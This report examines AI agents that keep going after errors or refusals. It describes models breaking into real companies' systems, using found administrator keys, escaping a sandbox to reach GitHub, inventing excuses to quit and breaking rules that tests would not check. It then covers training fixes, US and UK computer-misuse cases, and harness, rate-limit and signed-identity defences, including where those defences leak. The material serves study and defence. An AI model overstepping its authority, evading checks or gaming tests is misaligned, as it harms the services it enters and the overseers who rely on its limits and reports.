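The capture-the-flag figures come from 150 runs. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but no better than Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 had each broken into a real company's system. Mythos 5 did unusually badly on this test, so comparing the newest models only with it makes the progress look larger than it was. The second column shows steadier improvement and is more relevant to everyday agents because its tasks did not involve hacking.

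Anthropic warns against taking the absolute rates literally. An automated auditor ran the simulations and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Nobody knows how often real tasks are impossible or leave the agent's authority unclear. In the capture-the-flag version, the models did severe harm only when they had said, correctly, that something about the situation was fake. Some messages supposedly from humans were written by a language model and read that way. A model that does harm only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation is less worrying, unless it also mistakes the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

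Reruns of the original transcripts gave mixed results too. Opus 5 backed off every time when it continued from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the PyPI plan, but almost never when it continued from the point where the internal model had started to attack its target's neighbours. Mythos 5.1 backed off about 85% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second. Each rerun covered only one turn and began with another model's actions already in the context, so these results show how a model continues a bad run, not how likely it is to start one.

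### Training agents to stop

Both companies have described in general terms how they want their models to respond to an obstacle. Anthropic said it most wanted a model to recognise that a target was real and stop without being prompted. It added that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its environment. OpenAI said it had worked to reduce its model's tendency to take unwanted actions without permission in pursuit of the user's goal. A model trained only on solvable tasks gets no practice at stopping or holding back from unwanted actions, because stopping is always the wrong answer on those tasks.

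One remedy is to train on tasks that have no permitted solution. Anthropic describes taking an existing training task, adding a legitimate blocker that makes it impossible, and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the blocker. For the invoice agent, such a task might be a supplier's site that always returns a 403, with a working administrator's key in a nearby file. An agent that used the key to get the invoices would receive no reward.

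The difficulty is that an agent often can't tell whether a task is impossible or just hard, so a reward for stopping can also teach it to give up too soon. Suppose an agent estimates that a task is impossible with probability *q*. If the task is possible, further permitted attempts will finish it with probability *r*. The scorer gives 1 point for finishing and *s* points for stopping when the task really is impossible. Stopping earns more on average when

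q × s > (1 − q) × r

With *r* at 50% and a full point for a correct stop, the agent should stop as soon as *q* exceeds one third. At *q* = 40%, it would give up a 30% chance of finishing the task legitimately. Lowering *s* to 0.25 raises the threshold to two thirds, so the agent abandons fewer tasks that it could have completed. But the lower reward also makes cheating more attractive. If a forbidden route would work and go unnoticed 30% of the time, an agent that knows the task is impossible scores more on average by trying it than by stopping for 0.25 points. The scorer must then also detect and penalise the forbidden route.

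These numbers are invented, but Anthropic faced a similar trade-off when it trained Mythos 5. It had early versions of a few such tasks, and weak evidence that they made the model lazier. It trained one version of the model with these tasks, and another without them but with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version's alignment test results were slightly worse, but within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it for release.

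Anthropic now calls removing the tasks a mistake and believes it probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour. It also no longer thinks the tasks were particularly responsible for the laziness. In a later experiment, it took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and continued training with a wider range of alignment tasks. A language model then graded biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The average was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 2.8 after the extra alignment tasks, and 4.1 for Mythos 5 as released.

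That is encouraging, but the experiment was small and measured how the model justified its actions, not how many attempts it made or how often it stopped. It also mixed several kinds of alignment task, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the impossible ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many feasible tasks a model abandons after this training, which users would need to know to judge the downside.

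Models already give up without good reason. When Anthropic sorted the biased reasoning in Mythos 5's training into types, 18.6% of the flagged episodes involved a "manufactured excuse to give up", in which the model rationalized calling a task impossible. Biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 3% of episodes, so these excuses appeared in about one episode in 200. The largest category, at 42.1%, was arguing that a rule could be broken because the tests wouldn't check it. A scorer that accepts every claim of impossibility would reward manufactured excuses as well as honest reports, so the score has to depend on whether the task is really impossible.

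Tests need the same balance. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has now added simulated versions of the incidents to its pre-release testing. But a model could get a perfect score on impossible tasks by stopping at every obstacle, as Qwen3-8B nearly did in the experiment by Woo and colleagues. Each impossible task therefore needs to be paired with a similar task that has a permitted solution. Woo and colleagues' coding tasks included such a pair, with one service that recovered and one that always refused. To pass both tests, an invoice agent would have to collect the invoices from a site that recovered. At a site that always refused, it would have to leave the administrator's key alone and tell the user it had been denied access.

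## How the law treats repeated and disguised requests

Suppose the invoice agent gets a 403 and then logs in with the administrator's key, or keeps sending requests until the supplier's site slows down. Whether anyone has broken the law depends on the country and on what the agent did, because courts apply different rules to entering a system after a refusal, overloading it and guessing a secret. Most of the leading cases come from the United States, and almost all are older than AI agents.

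### Access after a block

The main US statute is the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from 1984. It punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access they have. It is mainly a criminal law, but a company that loses at least $5,000 within a year because of a violation can also sue under it. The Act doesn't define authorisation, so the courts have had to decide what counts.

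In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. His department's policy forbade this, but his login was valid, and the US Supreme Court decided that he hadn't violated the CFAA. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot enter a system or a part of it, and a bad purpose doesn't make permitted access a violation. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or contracts and policies can too.

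*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) concerned Power Ventures, a site that let people manage several social networks in one place. Facebook users gave Power access to their accounts, which it used to send promotional messages. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network address, but Power continued from other addresses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the users' consent had arguably been enough until the letter arrived, but not afterwards. The court compared this to borrowing a friend's key to a safe deposit box and arriving at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw you out even though your friend gave you permission to open the box. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if users shared their credentials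 willingly. Power later had to pay Facebook about $80,000, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that judgment in 2019.

The court gave the IP address block much less weight than the letter. Bypassing such a block would not by itself make access unauthorised, because a blocked user receives no explanation and might think someone else on the same address had caused the problem.

Two other cases involved pages that anyone could view without a password. In *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), 3Taps copied public advertisements from Craigslist and kept doing so through proxies after Craigslist sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP addresses. A federal trial court in California let the CFAA claim proceed, reasoning that the owner of a public site can still ban a particular visitor. The parties settled in 2015, so no appeals court reviewed the decision. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a data company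 copied public LinkedIn profiles despite a similar letter and technical blocks. The Ninth Circuit thought the CFAA probably didn't apply, because viewing a public page requires no authorization.

| Ruling | Password gate | Technical block | Notice to stop | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *3Taps*, federal trial court in California, 2013 | No | Yes | Yes | The claim could proceed |
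| *Power Ventures*, Ninth Circuit, 2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Violation after the notice |
| *Van Buren*, US Supreme Court, 2021 | Yes, but the officer had a valid login | No | Only a general policy | No violation |
| *hiQ*, Ninth Circuit, 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | Probably no violation |

*3Taps* and *hiQ* involved much the same barriers, but the courts reached different results. *hiQ* is the later decision and comes from the higher court, so within the Ninth Circuit a notice to stop now seems to matter under the CFAA mainly when there is also a password requirement. But *hiQ* was only a preliminary ruling. In November 2022, the trial judge found that the company had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and in December it accepted a $500,000 judgment and a ban on further scraping.

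The Ninth Circuit's point about address blocks applies well to agents. A dropped connection or a bare 403 explains about as little as an address block, and a 429 implies that the client may come back later. A page stating that AI agents must leave is much closer to Facebook's letter, but people at Power read that letter and decided to continue. Courts do not seem to have settled whether a notice that only a model has read counts as notice to the person or company behind it.

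### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store, and repeated this afterwards. Kaba (2025), a lawyer for Amazon, complained in a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, that Perplexity had "persistently refused to operate transparently". The Assistant didn't identify itself in Comet's user-agent string. Doing so would have let Amazon block it. The companies dispute whether Perplexity deliberately changed that string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

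Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California statute. According to MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025), Amazon argued that a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful. As in *Power Ventures*, the case involved password-protected accounts, consenting users and an explicit notice to stop. In March 2026, a federal trial judge in California temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon's site. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the judge found the access unauthorised regardless of the user's permission.

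On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* called this the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) didn't decide whether access was authorised, because he concluded that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. Using the gate metaphor from *Van Buren*, Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* says the case depended on who went through the gate, not on whether it was up or down.

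That conclusion depended on how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. The browser then sends any request to Amazon from the user's machine. Perplexity argued that its computers had therefore never entered Amazon's, and compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari filling in a customer's address at the checkout. It also said that the Assistant had no intent beyond the user's instructions. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Amazon's own expert had conceded that Perplexity's servers sent no requests directly to Amazon.

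Amazon replied that a browser displays pages passively, while the Assistant navigates the site by itself on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so its actions are Perplexity's. In a filing described in MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025), Amazon argued that the agent sends and receives the traffic, even if that traffic passes through the user's computer.

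Smith answered that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. He considered the Assistant a tool that the user had used to access Amazon. If the statute was ambiguous, the rule of lenity required the court to read it against liability, because the same words define a crime. He also worried that Amazon's reading could make Amazon's customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity. He distinguished *Power Ventures* because the court in that case had only assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers. Amazon's claim under the California statute failed for the same reason as its federal claim.

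EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, said this conclusion was legally and technically right. The Knight First Amendment Institute had warned that journalists and researchers also use tools that work through accounts their users share with them, and that a broad reading of the CFAA could prohibit these tools.

The ruling depends heavily on where the request comes from. If Perplexity ran the same browser on its own servers, the user could give the same order and Amazon would receive the same clicks, but Perplexity's computers would be contacting Amazon's. The court might well decide that case differently. Smith expressly left open whether a developer could control an agent so closely that the developer itself gains entry. Smith also said that the ruling didn't cover tort claims or stop Amazon from setting terms for its own users.

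Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon's next step was an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). If Amazon can show that, it may have the different record that Smith said could change the answer.

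At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that a claim about what Perplexity's employees had done might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim would partly avoid the puzzle about the agent, because employees are people with intentions of their own. In the latest ruling, reported on 1 December, the judge dismissed parts of the amended suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). This means only that Amazon's allegations could support a claim if they are true, and Amazon still has to prove them.

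Amazon has meanwhile turned to contract law. In September, it blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Users saw a pop-up stating that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke conditions they had agreed to. According to Constantin, Amazon alleges that Muse doesn't identify itself and apparently stores customers' credentials, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords. The pop-up reaches the user directly, and under Smith's ruling the user is the one who accesses the site. A user who reads it and sends the agent back probably breaches the contract. It is less clear whether they also violate the CFAA, because the court in *Power Ventures* held that breaking a website's terms isn't enough by itself.

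### When the requests do harm

An owner can also sue over the load that requests put on a computer without relying on the CFAA, by claiming trespass to chattels. This is an old civil claim for interfering with someone's movable property, and courts in several US states have applied it to computers.

Bidder's Edge collected listings from auction sites and sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day, at most 1.53% of all the requests eBay received. eBay blocked its IP addresses, but Bidder's Edge continued through proxies. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal trial court applied California law and ordered Bidder's Edge to stop. The judge accepted that the requests took up little capacity, but reasoned that if he allowed them, others would do the same, and together they could slow or crash eBay's system. The companies settled while an appeal was pending.

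Three years later, the California Supreme Court made the requirement of harm clearer in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel engineer had sent six critical emails to up to 35,000 employees over nearly two years. Intel told him to stop and tried to block his messages, but he got around the blocks by using other computers. The court ruled for him by four votes to three because the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired how they worked. The time staff spent reading and discussing the emails didn't count as harm to the machines. The majority read *eBay* as a case of threatened harm, so in California merely unwelcome requests aren't this kind of trespass.

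The eBay judge's worry fits agents fairly well, since a million shopping agents might overload a store's site even if each adds almost nothing to its traffic. After *Hamidi*, however, the site would need evidence that such an overload is likely, and would also have to explain why one agent's owner should be held responsible for the others' traffic.

The CFAA separately prohibits sending commands or data to intentionally cause damage to a computer without authorisation, even if the sender was allowed to contact it. The Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. In *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011), a union arranged thousands of calls and emails that overloaded a homebuilder's email system and filled its voicemail. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan and three other states, let the damage claim proceed because the company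 alleged that the union meant to cause the disruption. It rejected the claim of unauthorised access because anyone may call or email a company.

An agent that starts a retry storm by mistake would probably not violate this provision, because nobody intended the damage. But if someone was knowingly using the system without authorisation, the CFAA also covers damage they cause recklessly and, in some cases, without any fault.

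An English court reached a similar result by relying on consent. In *DPP v. Lennon* (2006), a teenager whose employer had dismissed him used a program to send the company about five million emails, most of which appeared to come from a manager there. Prosecutors charged him under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 with modifying the company's computers without authorisation. The trial judge threw out the case, reasoning that a mail server exists to receive email. The High Court disagreed, holding that a company implicitly consents to email from strangers but not to messages sent to disrupt its system. The court reasoned that the company would have let him send one email about his dismissal if he had asked, but not half a million. He later pleaded guilty and received a two-month curfew.

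Each of Lennon's emails was harmless by itself. The High Court's question resembles the test for rate-limit evasion because both depend on what the owner would accept if it knew about all the requests.

Parliament has since rewritten the offence, so *Lennon* is now useful mainly for its reasoning on consent. The Act now covers any act that a person knows is unauthorised, if they intend to impair a computer or are reckless about doing so. A series of acts counts as one act, and temporary impairment is enough. A company is therefore more exposed in the UK than under the US provision on intentional damage if it knows its agents are overloading a site and keeps them running after receiving a demand to stop.

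### Guessing addresses and guessing passwords

In 2010, Daniel Spitler noticed that AT&T's website returned an iPad owner's email address when the requested URL contained the serial number of that iPad's SIM card. He wrote a script that posed as an iPad and tried one serial number after another, collecting about 114,000 email addresses. Andrew Auernheimer helped him and passed the list to a journalist. A jury in New Jersey convicted Auernheimer of conspiring to violate the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison.

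In *United States v. Auernheimer* (2014), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the conviction because prosecutors should not have brought the case in New Jersey. Neither man had been there, and AT&T's servers were in Texas and Georgia. The court therefore never decided whether the script's access was unauthorised. In a footnote on New Jersey's computer crime law, it did remark that there was no evidence of the script breaching a password gate or other code-based barrier, but that remark doesn't bind later courts.

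The disagreement is about whether a serial number in a web address is more like a house number or a key. AT&T's server required no password and responded to anyone, which favours the first view. *hiQ* also supports that view for public pages, but it doesn't settle the matter because it concerned profiles that members had chosen to make public. AT&T never published these addresses, and each one revealed a single customer's details to whoever supplied the right number. A long random link to a private document works in much the same way, and most people would call trying millions of such links an attempt to get at private information.

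Agent Meltdowns described an agent that wrote a program to guess variants of a missing file's address. Under the Third Circuit's remark and *hiQ*, guessing addresses this way would probably not be unauthorised access in the United States, as long as the agent found only pages open to everyone. This would be less certain if the guessed addresses had led to other people's invoices.

Guessing passwords is an easier case, because a login page is about as clear a barrier as a website can have. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld the CFAA conviction of a student who had released one of the first internet worms, which spread partly by trying likely passwords in quick succession. Attempting to violate the CFAA is also a crime, so a failed guess can be enough if the person intended to get in. The UK's Computer Misuse Act covers failed guesses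 more directly. Its basic offence requires only that someone make a computer perform a function in order to gain access they know is unauthorised, and checking a wrong password is such a function.

An account holder who mistypes their own password a few times commits no offence in either country, because they are allowed to enter the account. Using a found key can be worse than guessing a password wrongly, because the administrator's key lets the invoice agent into a part of the system that the supplier closed to the agent's user.

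### Whose intent counts

Morris did not want his worm to do much damage. He programmed it to check whether a computer already had a copy and usually to leave that computer alone if it did, but he underestimated how often it would copy itself anyway, and many machines crashed. The Second Circuit held that, under the statute as it then stood, a conviction required intent to gain unauthorised access but not intent to cause damage. Morris had that intent because he chose to enter other people's computers and to guess passwords to do so.

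An agent may enter an account without any person having decided that it should. The user asked for invoices, the company that runs the agent wanted documents collected, and the model's developer wanted it to be useful for many tasks. None of them intended to enter an administrator's account. The agent chose to do it, but in Smith's reading of the CFAA, the agent is a tool and can't violate the Act. A prosecutor could therefore struggle to find anyone who intentionally accessed that account.

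Smith's reasoning is strongest when the agent does what the user asked, as the Assistant did when customers told it to shop, and weaker when the agent chooses a step the user never mentioned and might have forbidden. The 2026 incidents, in which agents broke into systems nobody had asked them to enter, weaken Perplexity's claim that the software has no intent apart from the user's. But treating the developer as the intruder would make the developer liable under a criminal statute for choices it neither made nor knew about.

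It is much easier to hold people responsible for what an agent does if they knew about it. A user who sees that the agent has used the administrator's key and tells it to continue now intends the access. A company that receives a complaint about its agent and keeps the agent running is in much the same position as Power Ventures after Facebook's letter. A developer probably has the strongest defence if it gave the agent no means of disguise and acted on reports of misuse.

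Companies that sell tools for disguising requests may also be liable. Reddit has sued several businesses, accusing them of scraping its content. One is Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company that sells proxies and scraping tools. Koenig (2026), in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims*, reported in December that a federal judge in New York largely refused to dismiss the claims against Oxylabs. The judge did not excuse the company just because it also offers its tool for legitimate purposes. This too was an early ruling, and the allegations have not been proved.

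Civil courts can hold people liable for carelessness without finding that anyone intended harm. Under a California statute in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. If the invoice agent locks the supplier's staff out of their accounts, a California court would probably ask whether the company running it took reasonable care, for instance by capping login attempts.

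### Where engineering norms and legal rules part

Engineers and courts accept different kinds of notice that access is refused. Under the HTTP specification, a 403 response is enough reason not to repeat a request automatically, while the Ninth Circuit wanted something like a letter before it called access unauthorised. An agent that waits for that kind of notice will have ignored many refusals that the service's engineers meant seriously.

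Changing identity also matters less in law than it does to a service that counts requests. In *Power Ventures*, switching addresses was mainly evidence that the company knew Facebook didn't want it there. Hamidi won against Intel even though he had evaded its blocks. But a false name can make an innocent explanation unconvincing, and it may breach a contract or support a fraud claim.

Spacing out requests helps a defendant against a claim about server load, since well-spaced requests are unlikely to impair the server. Bidder's Edge sent 100,000 requests a day, and eBay's case against it still depended on what other companies might do later. Spacing is no defence to a claim of unauthorised access, because the CFAA sets no minimum number or rate of attempts, and one login with a key the agent found could be enough.

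Some harmful retries fall outside all of these rules. If an agent charges a customer twice, the customer can demand the money back under ordinary contract or consumer law, but a computer misuse statute would be of little use because the agent had permission to use the payment service.

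## Limits set by the agent's software and by the services it calls

A lawsuit can begin only after the agent has used the administrator's key, but the harness can block the tool call before it runs, and the service can reject the request when it arrives. Neither relies on the model's judgment. However, the harness often can't predict what a tool call will do, especially if the call starts a program, and the service often can't identify who is behind a request.

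### A harness that can stop the agent

Suppose a developer wants the invoice agent to get past a brief fault at the supplier's site but to stop when the supplier refuses. Ordinary code can do most of this. The harness first classifies each failure by its status code, before the error reaches the model:

| Failure | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| 503, or a dropped connection during a read | Retries with backoff, up to three attempts in total |
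| 429 | Pauses all calls to that service for as long as the service asks |
| 400 | Returns the error to the model so that it can correct the request |
| 401 or 403 | Counts a refusal and doesn't retry |
| 404 | Returns the error to the model and counts a miss |
| Timeout after a payment or other action | Repeats it only with the original idempotency key, and otherwise asks the user |
| Anything else | Returns the error without retrying |

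This step fails when the status code is missing or misleading. A service may enforce a rate limit by dropping the connection, and many tools return only a sentence of text. Woo and colleagues' recovery layer had to identify errors from the wording of such messages, and it missed most of them. Tool developers can help by passing on the original status code.

Second, only the harness retries. The developer switches off retries in the client library and the tool wrapper. The harness also stores the final error. If the model repeats the call within the next few minutes, the harness returns that error without contacting the service, which stops the model from acting as another retry layer. In the earlier example, where three layers turned one failure into 36 requests, the service would receive three.

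Third, all subagents, scheduled runs and new sessions share one budget for each service. The harness keeps it in a store outside any single process, so restarting the agent doesn't refill it.

The harness also counts refusals separately from faults. A retry budget wouldn't stop an agent that tries one forbidden address after every page it fetches, because successful requests refill the budget and first attempts don't draw on it. The refusal count should therefore never go down unless a person resets it. After three refusals, for example, the harness could block all further calls to that service for the rest of the task. Three is arbitrary, and an agent checking 500 links for errors would need a much higher limit.

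After a single rejected login, the harness doesn't retry automatically, and it blocks that credential for every subagent and scheduled job until the user confirms or replaces it. It's safer still if the harness holds the passwords and sends each one only to the site it belongs to. The model can then request a login but can't choose which password to use.

Finally, the harness reports that it has stopped retrying: "Stopped after 3 attempts. The supplier's site returned 503 each time. The agent downloaded no invoices. Do not call this tool again in this task." It adds this to the conversation as a new message after the failed call, where Woo and colleagues found such notes worked best. It also shows the message directly to the user, because the agents in *Agent Meltdowns* disclosed only about half of their riskier behaviour.

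The shell is the biggest hole in this design. If the model writes and runs a program that guesses 5,000 addresses, the harness counts one tool call. The developer can close most of this hole by sending all of the agent's network traffic through a proxy that applies the same counters. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to read the status codes, and it can also remove any credential that the harness didn't supply. An agent that escapes its sandbox also escapes the proxy, as OpenAI's long-running model did when it found a way to reach GitHub.

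### Ten subagents with one quota

Suppose the supplier accepts 60 requests per account in each calendar minute, and ten subagents have to fetch 60 invoices each. Each subagent's harness knows the limit and keeps to it, but none of them knows about the other nine. Together they send 600 requests in the first minute. The supplier accepts 60 and rejects 540, and each harness sends every rejected request twice more before giving up. If the models then repeat their failed calls at the start of every minute, the totals are as follows:

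| | Ten separate limits | One common budget |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the first minute | 1,680 | 60 |
| Invoices fetched in the first minute | 60 | 60 |
| Requests until all 600 invoices have arrived | 8,700 | 600 |
| Time needed | 9 to 10 minutes | 9 to 10 minutes |

The 8,100 extra requests gain nothing. If the supplier also counts rejected requests, the subagents with separate limits could take much longer to finish, and if it treats the traffic as abuse, they may not finish at all.

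The simplest way to share a budget is to give each subagent six requests a minute. The subagents don't need to communicate, but this wastes capacity when the work is uneven. If one subagent has 330 invoices to fetch and the other nine have 30 each, the nine finish in five minutes and the one with 330 takes 55. With a shared counter, any subagent can use what the others leave, and the whole job takes ten minutes. The developer should still cap what one subagent may take, so that a runaway subagent can't use up the whole budget. If the store that holds the counter fails, the subagents can fall back on six requests a minute each.

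The harness has to count each request against the budget before sending it. If it counts only afterwards, ten subagents that start together can all send the same outdated password before the first rejection comes back. That makes ten failed logins, enough to lock the account on many sites, even though the rule allowed only one. It is better to let one subagent log in first and share the session.

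A shared budget covers only the agents that use it. If the user also runs another company's agent on the same account, only the service provider can count the requests from both.

### What a framework supplies

Developers can get some of these parts ready-made. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework for agents that run on small models. It includes circuit breakers, retries with jitter, and bulkheads, which stop one failing part from using up a program's whole capacity. It can also pass a time limit down through the layers, so that a lower layer doesn't keep working after its caller has given up. Developers can list which tools an agent may call, set a daily budget, and inject repeatable faults to test these controls.

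Most of these features deal with faults. A circuit breaker allows requests to a service again after a pause, which suits a service that has crashed but not one that has refused. The listed reliability features include no separate counter for refusals. EffGen also coordinates rate limits, but Srivastava and colleagues describe this as part of its connections to model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. This helps when subagents compete for a provider's allowance. A developer would presumably have to add something similar for the supplier's website.

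The benchmarks in the paper test tool use, reasoning and memory, so they don't show how well these controls would contain a persistent agent.

### Counting calls that are never quite the same

A harness that looks for loops might stop the agent after three identical calls. But if the agent asks for "invoice-09.pdf", then "invoice_09.pdf", then "Invoice-Sept.pdf", and gets a 404 each time, the harness counts each call only once, and the agent can continue indefinitely. The agents in Kraishan's experiment also usually changed the arguments when they kept calling the same tool.

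The developer can count more broadly, at the price of stopping more legitimate work:

| What the harness counts | What it catches | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | The same request in a loop | The model changes one character |
| All calls to one tool | Changed arguments | The model switches tools, or has many files to read |
| Failed requests to one service | Changed arguments and switched tools | The model goes to a mirror or another site |
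| Refusals in the whole task | Switched services too | A long task meets several unrelated refusals |

Counting failed requests to one service is probably the best single choice, because an agent that reads many files successfully doesn't add to the count.

An attack on Perplexity in late 2026 shows how much more a limit on all failed requests can block than a rule against repeating the same request. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026), an attacker's agent guessed the names of secret files in the company's cloud storage. The logs recorded 3,681 failed lookups in 14 hours, for more than 3,300 different names. A rule against asking for the same name twice would have blocked about a tenth of them. At its average pace, the agent would have reached a limit of 20 failed lookups, whatever the names, in about five minutes.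 The attacker controlled the agent's harness and was unlikely to install such a limit, but a service can also count failed lookups and enforce one.

### Quotas that a program can read

Many agents learn about a limit only when they hit it. Polli, Martínez Ruiz and Miller (2026), in *RateLimit header fields for HTTP*, propose two standard headers that would let a client slow down beforehand. The supplier might send:

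RateLimit-Policy: "permin";q=60;w=60

RateLimit: "permin";r=12;t=20

The first line states the policy, a quota (q) of 60 requests in a window (w) of 60 seconds. The second gives the client's current allowance, at most 12 more requests (r) in the next 20 seconds (t). A policy can also count bytes or simultaneous requests. An optional partition key shows which quota a request used, which helps a client that works for several users.

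These headers make a shared budget more accurate but don't replace it. If ten subagents each read that 12 requests remain, they may send 120 in total. A proxy between the agent and the supplier may also resend requests without notifying the agent, so the supplier can count more requests than the harness does. The harness should keep the shared count of remaining requests and lower it whenever the supplier reports fewer.

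Clients can also misread the numbers. In an example from the draft, a service allows 10,000 requests per 1,000 seconds, an average of 10 a second, and reports that 10,000 remain for the next 10 seconds. A client that divides the remaining requests by the remaining time will send 1,000 a second. Polli and colleagues advise such a service to report a smaller remainder or add a second quota over a shorter window. They also warn that if every client's quota resets at 18:00, all the clients may return then, so the service should add jitter to the reset times it sends.

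If a response contains both a RateLimit header and Retry-After, the client has to follow Retry-After. A harness needs a rule for very long waits, because a faulty server could send "Retry-After: 1000000", which is more than 11 days. For a wait of an hour, the harness can save the task and schedule a new run instead of keeping the model in its loop. If the wait exceeds some limit, the harness should ask the user.

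The draft also gives services three machine-readable reasons for rejecting a request, which help with the guessing that a bare 429 leaves to the client. The last column is a suggestion for agents and isn't part of the draft:

| Reason | Status code | Sensible response from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Quota exceeded | 429 | Wait, and send fewer requests |
| Temporarily reduced capacity | 503 | Slow down until the service recovers |
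| Abnormal usage detected | 429 | Stop, and tell the user |

None of these reasons signals a lasting refusal. For that, a service can send a 403 with a plain explanation, such as "This site does not admit automated clients. Waiting or changing accounts will not help. Write to this address to ask for access." In Anthropic's reruns, a similar banner made Opus 4.7 much less likely to act against a real company's site, which suggests that such an explanation would have some effect. On login pages, a detailed explanation would conflict with OWASP's advice to keep error messages vague, so a service could email the details to the account holder instead.

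The headers are hints and, as Polli and colleagues state, can't prevent a client from sending requests. They are also still a proposal, and the May 2026 version had an expiry date of 24 November. Pardue, in *draft-ietf-httpapi-ratelimit-headers-10 early Httpdir review*, marked the previous version "Not Ready" because of many small problems, although the design seemed sound.

### Signed identities

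A service can apply a fair limit only if it knows which requests belong together, and network addresses and User-Agent strings are poor evidence of that. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose that agents sign their requests. The draft comes from Web Bot Auth, an IETF working group, and works like this:

1. The agent's operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address.
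2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address in a header called Signature-Agent.
3. The site fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the site can log, limit or block requests by that web address, as it now does by network address.

A valid signature proves only that someone who holds the key signed the request, not that the operator is honest or that the site's owner has allowed the request. A related IETF proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would also let the operator publish the agent's purpose and how many requests to expect from it.

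If ten subagents on ten cloud machines all sign their requests with one identity, the site can count them together instead of treating them as ten visitors. But a million customers of one agent company might also share an identity, and a limit of 60 requests a minute would be far too low for all of them. The protocol doesn't authenticate the people behind an agent, so the site would still need logins or some other way to tell customers apart.

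An operator can also abandon a blocked web address and start again with a new one. Meunier and Major accept this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. A site could give unknown identities a small allowance and raise it over time. This would discourage operators from starting again, but it would also put new, small operators at a disadvantage.

Signatures wouldn't have settled the dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity either. Perplexity could have used them to prove that it sent the signed requests, but an unsigned request might still have come from anyone, including Perplexity.

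### What speed and volume reveal

Perplexity's account of the attack, published on 2 December, shows how much a service can learn from traffic that doesn't honestly identify its sender. The attacker was a criminal who wanted cloud credentials to use AI models at someone else's expense, so the case isn't evidence of how an ordinary agent behaves after an error.

The attacker began with a few disposable accounts and a low rate of requests. On 2 November, the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes to some 28,000 guessed addresses in Perplexity's web interface, an average of 62 a second. Punto Informatico's *Perplexity rileva e blocca furto di token con tool AI* reports a rate of 200 a second, which must have been a short peak. Two bursts the next day averaged 10 and 14 a second.

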